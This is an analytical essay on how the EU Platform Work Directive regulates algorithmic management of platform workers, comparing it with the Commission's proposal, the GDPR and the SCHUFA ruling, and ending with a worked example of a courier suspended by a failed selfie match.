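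The ban also covers only personal data, so a prediction about a whole depot that used truly anonymous statistics might escape it. The proposal that gave this example would not clearly have solved the problem, because it placed its amendment in an article about personal data. In the 2026 brief, Adams-Prassl closes this gap by extending the ban to anonymised data.

### Undue pressure

Recommendation 4 concerned Article 7(2) of the proposal, which already banned platforms from using monitoring and decision-making systems in any manner that put "undue pressure" on workers or endangered their physical or mental health. An app that keeps shortening delivery times until couriers run red lights would be an obvious candidate for the ban.

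The ban was in a paragraph based on health and safety law, which generally protects only employees, and Article 10 of the proposal did not extend that paragraph to the self-employed. The University of Oxford post therefore suggested moving the ban to Article 6(5), which did cover them. The main concern was couriers whom platforms had wrongly classed as self-employed.

Article 12(3) of the Platform Work Directive prohibits undue pressure on "platform workers", which Article 2 defines as people who have, or are deemed to have, an employment relationship. A misclassified courier is entitled to this protection, but she may first have to win a dispute about her status. The rule does not protect a genuinely self-employed courier, even if she uses the same app.

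According to the Directive's recitals, health and safety rights are specific to workers under EU law. That explains why platforms do not owe the self-employed a full workplace risk assessment, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude them from a simple ban on excessive pressure. A better objection is that the EU may have lacked the legal power to include them. It could cover the self-employed in this chapter because it was protecting their personal data, and a ban on excessive pressure looks more like a safety rule. Still, the pressure comes from software that processes data about the courier's speed, location and refusals, so extending the ban to the self-employed as a data protection measure was at least arguable.

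Moving the ban to Article 7 would have had two further advantages, which the post did not mention. Data protection authorities can enforce Article 7 with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each country sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 12. Article 28 also allows countries to let unions and employers depart from Article 12, but not Article 7, in agreements that respect the overall protection of platform workers.

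## When must a human monitor, make or review a decision?

The Directive requires a human to make every decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform. Software may make other decisions alone where the GDPR allows it, but the platform must explain them and, on request, review them. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its systems at least every two years. The Commission's proposal contained looser duties to explain, review and evaluate, and did not require a human to make any decision. In May 2022, Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth asked for a human to be involved in every decision to dismiss a worker, and for impact assessments that workers could read.

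### Four roles for a human

In their post for the University of Oxford law blog, the three authors describe two roles besides the familiar human "in the loop", who takes part in an individual decision before it takes effect. A human "after the loop" explains or reviews a decision that software has already made, and a human "above the loop" looks for harm in the system as a whole.

Suppose an app scores couriers and suspends anyone whose score falls below a threshold. A human in the loop would review a courier's case before the app suspended her. A human after the loop would hear her complaint about the suspension. A human above the loop might compare hundreds of suspensions and find that the score penalises couriers who work in hilly districts.

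The proposal before the Council of the European Union provided for a human above the loop and a human after the loop, but not a human in the loop. Article 7(1) created the first role by requiring platforms to evaluate regularly how automated decisions affected working conditions. Platforms would have needed enough competent staff for this, and could not have dismissed those staff for overriding the software. Article 8 created the second role. It would have let a worker ask for an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affected her working conditions, discuss it with a contact person and request a review. The three authors welcomed Article 8 because lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained.

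The 2023 Blueprint added a fourth role, "before the loop". Adams-Prassl and colleagues use the term for informing and consulting workers' representatives, which Article 9 of the proposal covered. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, an outline for a discussion at New York University, uses it more broadly for involving affected people in shaping an automated process. Employers buy most management software from outside vendors, but the Blueprint argues that workers can still help shape it because employers usually customise it before use. For example, an employer can consult its staff about which monitoring features to switch on in Microsoft Teams, even though Microsoft cannot consult every workplace that uses the software.

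### The argument from contractual necessity

The three authors thought that the GDPR would not supply the missing human in the loop. Their argument has four steps:

1. The limits that Article 22 of the GDPR puts on automated decisions do not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person.
2. Article 6(5) of the proposal would have let platforms process only personal data that were "strictly necessary" for performing the worker's contract.
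3. A system that manages workers has to process their data, so a platform could lawfully use one only if it was strictly necessary for the contract.
4. Decisions by such a system would therefore fall within the exemption in Article 22, and the software could take them alone.

They rightly called this outcome "slightly strange", because a strict rule on data would have made it easier for platforms to remove humans from decisions.

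But Article 6(5) of the proposal applied the word "necessary" to data, while the exemption in the GDPR applies it to a decision. A delivery platform needs a courier's location to offer her nearby orders, so her location data may well be strictly necessary for the contract. That does not make it necessary for software to close her account when the data show a detour, since a manager could look at the same data and decide. The third step infers that a system is necessary because the data are, and the fourth infers that a decision is necessary because the system is, but neither inference is safe.

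The argument works better against the Blueprint's own scheme. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would require the use of the system itself, and not only the data, to be strictly necessary for the contract, unless a legal obligation or someone's vital interests justified it. An employer relying on the contract would have to show that automated dismissal was necessary for it, and doing so would also meet the condition for the exemption. So they had good reason to include a separate ban on automated dismissal, even if they had overstated the problem in the Commission's scheme.

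Workers would still have had the right to human intervention after an exempt decision, because the proposal's recitals kept Article 22 of the GDPR in force. Article 8 of the proposal added a right to a review. A suspended courier could have had a human review the suspension, but possibly only after losing several days' work.

### What SCHUFA changes

Nineteen months after the post, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first answered some of these questions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

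The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have been left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally could not.

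The judgment also weakens the argument from contractual necessity. The CJEU said that where national law authorises automated decisions, the processing must meet the conditions of Article 22 and, separately, the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing. The court was discussing the exemption for decisions authorised by law, not the one for contracts, but if the requirements are separate, a platform that meets the general rules does not automatically qualify for an exemption under Article 22.

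The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A platform therefore needs an exemption before it starts suspending couriers automatically.

On Adams-Prassl's reading of *SCHUFA*, Article 22 would still apply if a manager approved nearly every suspension that the software recommended. The reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the case, in which one organisation calculated a score and a bank acted on it. A platform that does both has the information that the bank lacked, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. Adams-Prassl wrote in 2025 that the ruling had added to the confusion about Article 22.

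The uncertainty is itself a problem for couriers. A platform can argue that instant suspension is necessary to stop fraud, and a courier may have to go to court to find out whether the platform is right. The authors could have used this uncertainty alone to argue for a clear ban.

### A human for every dismissal

Recommendation 2 of the University of Oxford post would have added fully automated dismissal to the practices that Article 6(5) banned. The authors did not want a human involved in every decision, because this would "undercut the value" of automation altogether. An app that offers thousands of orders an hour could hardly work if someone had to approve each one.

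The Blueprint adds that people who must approve too many recommendations get tired and start to rubber-stamp them. It also argues that a general rule for "significant" decisions is hard to apply when a decision has several stages. For example, recruitment software might rank applicants, and a manager might then read every application but pay less attention to the bottom 10%. A human has formally rejected those applicants, but the ranking may have determined the outcome.

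Dismissal avoids much of this difficulty. Employment law already has to identify when it happens, for example to calculate pay and notice, so a rule about human involvement can apply at a definite moment. Adams-Prassl and colleagues also considered dismissal uniquely harmful, and thought that the exemptions in Article 22 left it unclear whether dismissal could legally be automated.

These reasons fit ordinary employment better than platform work. A platform rarely needs to dismiss a courier, because it can cut off her income by suspending her account or no longer offering her orders. A ban limited to automated termination would therefore have been easy to avoid. According to the recitals of the European Union's Directive, platforms sometimes restrict an account without formally ending the relationship. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate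 an account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". This rule also protects the self-employed and goes further than Recommendation 2.

The wider rule is hard to apply because the recitals define a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. If an app gives fewer orders to couriers who often refuse them, it is hard to tell whether it is distributing work or restricting accounts. On a broad reading, managers would have to approve a great many small decisions, which would make the rubber-stamping that the Blueprint warned about likely. A narrow reading would let a platform cut a courier's orders to almost nothing without any human deciding to do so. The condition of "equivalent detriment" suggests that only serious restrictions should count, but the text does not make this explicit.

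Even for plain suspensions, the human's decision may be a formality. Official guidance on the GDPR says that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. Article 10(5) of the Directive says only that a human being must take the decision. Article 10(2) requires competence, training, authority and protection from retaliation, but only for the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, and a platform could have someone else approve suspensions. Surely a person who clicks "approve" without looking has not taken a decision on the better reading of the Directive, but it would help if national laws said so explicitly. The Blueprint mentions some possible tests, such as how much information and support the person has and how far they are liable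 for mistakes.

Adams-Prassl has since become more sceptical of human decision-makers in general. In the 2025 outline he asks whether there should be a general right to a human decision, and argues that research on automation does not support an outright ban. Human intervention can make some decisions worse. His position is still consistent with Recommendation 2, since he considers targeted bans possible and gives dismissal as his example. But it means that the case for Article 10(5) has to rest on responsibility, and on the courier's interest in having someone consider her circumstances before she loses her work, rather than on the assumption that humans decide more accurately.

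### Assessing the whole system

A human who reviews suspensions one at a time may never notice that the software treats a whole group unfairly. To address this, Article 7(1) of the proposal required regular evaluation, which the University of Oxford post called promising but far short of what experts wanted. The word "regular" was vague, and platforms did not have to record or share the results. Recommendation 1 was therefore to require documented impact assessments with a set review date, available on request to workers, their representatives and the authorities.

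The Blueprint had identified the same weaknesses in the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing of personal data. An organisation can keep this assessment to itself. It has to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", a duty that the Blueprint calls very weak in practice. It may not have to assess a system at all if the data are anonymous.

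Kelly-Lyth and Thomas (2023), in *Algorithmic management*, propose an assessment designed for the workplace to complement general rules. Lawmakers can ban practices that are harmful everywhere, but an employer who examines a particular system in a particular workplace can find risks that lawmakers did not anticipate. The assessment should start when the software is being designed, so that employers can find harms before installing it, and continue while it is in use. The article measures systems against the Good Work Charter, which brings together legal rights and ethical principles for the workplace, so an assessor would consider the quality of people's work as well as the protection of their data. They also suggest how legislation could keep employers from having to do the same assessment twice.

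Under the Blueprint, which Kelly-Lyth co-wrote and which refers to this article for more detail, the employer carries out the impact assessment every year and consults workers' representatives when identifying risks and safeguards. The employer describes the system, gives figures on how it operates, judges whether the safeguards work and records what changed because of the consultation. The public can read a version without trade secrets, while representatives and regulators receive the full text. Adams-Prassl and colleagues took the idea for these assessments partly from environmental law, which has required impact assessments in Europe since 1985.

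The Directive adopts much of this but divides it between two articles. Article 8 requires a data protection impact assessment for every automated monitoring or decision-making system on a platform. The platform must seek the views of the people who work through it and their representatives in every case, not only "where appropriate", and give the assessment to workers' representatives. Article 10 requires a separate evaluation, at least every two years, of how automated decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results automatically, while individual workers and the authorities can request the results.

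This meets most of Recommendation 1. Article 10 sets a maximum interval between evaluations and specifies who must be informed of them, but it does not list what an evaluation must contain or expressly require a written report. The Directive also adds a duty that Recommendation 1 did not mention. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must act to prevent more decisions of that kind, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

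The Directive's two-year interval between evaluations is long for software that a platform can change overnight, and the Blueprint's annual assessment would catch problems sooner. The Directive also creates some of the duplication that Kelly-Lyth and Thomas wanted to avoid. A platform with employees may have to assess the same app separately for data protection, its effects on people, and health and safety.

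Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023), in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, call the Commission's provisions ambitious. Evaluation is among the hardest of them to carry out. To find out whether an app gives migrants worse shifts, a platform needs to know which couriers are migrants. Measuring harm may therefore require more data about workers, but the Directive bars platforms from using their management software to infer such facts. A voluntary, anonymous survey, separate from that software, would probably solve the problem, though it would miss couriers who do not answer, who may have the most to fear.

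### Explanation and review

The proposal gave platforms one week to answer a worker who asked for a review, and let countries give small and medium-sized companies two. Article 11 of the Directive gives every platform two weeks, but the reply must be precise and written, and representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law allows. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing pay, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The proposal required reasons but set no deadline.

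If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision or, where this is impossible, pay compensation. The platform also has two weeks to reply to a request for review, but that period starts with the request. A courier who asks for a review ten days after the decision may therefore get her answer on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction.

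The Blueprint's right to a review is broader than the Directive's in one respect. It would require an employer to correct any decision based on wrong facts or on a system that cannot do its job, such as a performance score built on irrelevant criteria. The Directive requires correction only if the decision infringed a right. A decision based on inaccurate data will often do so, since accuracy is a principle of the GDPR, but one that applies an irrelevant criterion to accurate data may not. Article 11 ("Human review") does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who took the decision.

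Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms. They must rely on that regulation for explanations and complaints. The exclusion does not cover Article 10(5), so a human must still decide whether to suspend them.

### A suspended courier

Suppose a delivery app asks a courier for a selfie on a Friday evening. The software fails to match it to her earlier photo, concludes that someone else is using her account and suspends her at once. In fact, the street was dark. Her position under each law is as follows:

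| Question | GDPR | Proposal | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software suspend her alone? | Only under an exemption | Only under a GDPR exemption | No |
| When must she get written reasons? | Article 22 does not require them | No deadline | By the day the suspension takes effect |
| How soon must the platform answer her objection? | Article 22 sets no deadline | One week, or up to two for smaller companies | Two weeks |

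Under the GDPR, she would argue that losing her income affects her significantly and that no human took part in the decision. The platform would reply that it needs to suspend accounts to perform its contracts safely. She could answer that even if checking identity is necessary, a person could have compared the two photos. If the court accepted the exemption, she would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

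The proposal would have left that dispute unresolved but given her a contact person and a reply within a week or two. If the reviewer saw that the photos matched, she might have returned to work by the following Friday. She would still have lost a week's earnings, and could have claimed compensation only if the suspension had infringed her rights.

Once national law implements the Directive, the software may flag the failed match, but a human must decide whether to suspend her. That person might look at the dark photo and ask for another. If they suspend her anyway, she gets the reasons at once but may wait longer for a review than under the proposal.

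Platforms are likely to argue that software should be able to freeze a flagged account until a manager is available, because an impostor could otherwise go on delivering all weekend. But a freeze stops the courier from working, so it appears to be a restriction that only a human may impose, and Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. A platform that wants to act on a flag over the weekend therefore needs someone on duty to make the decision.
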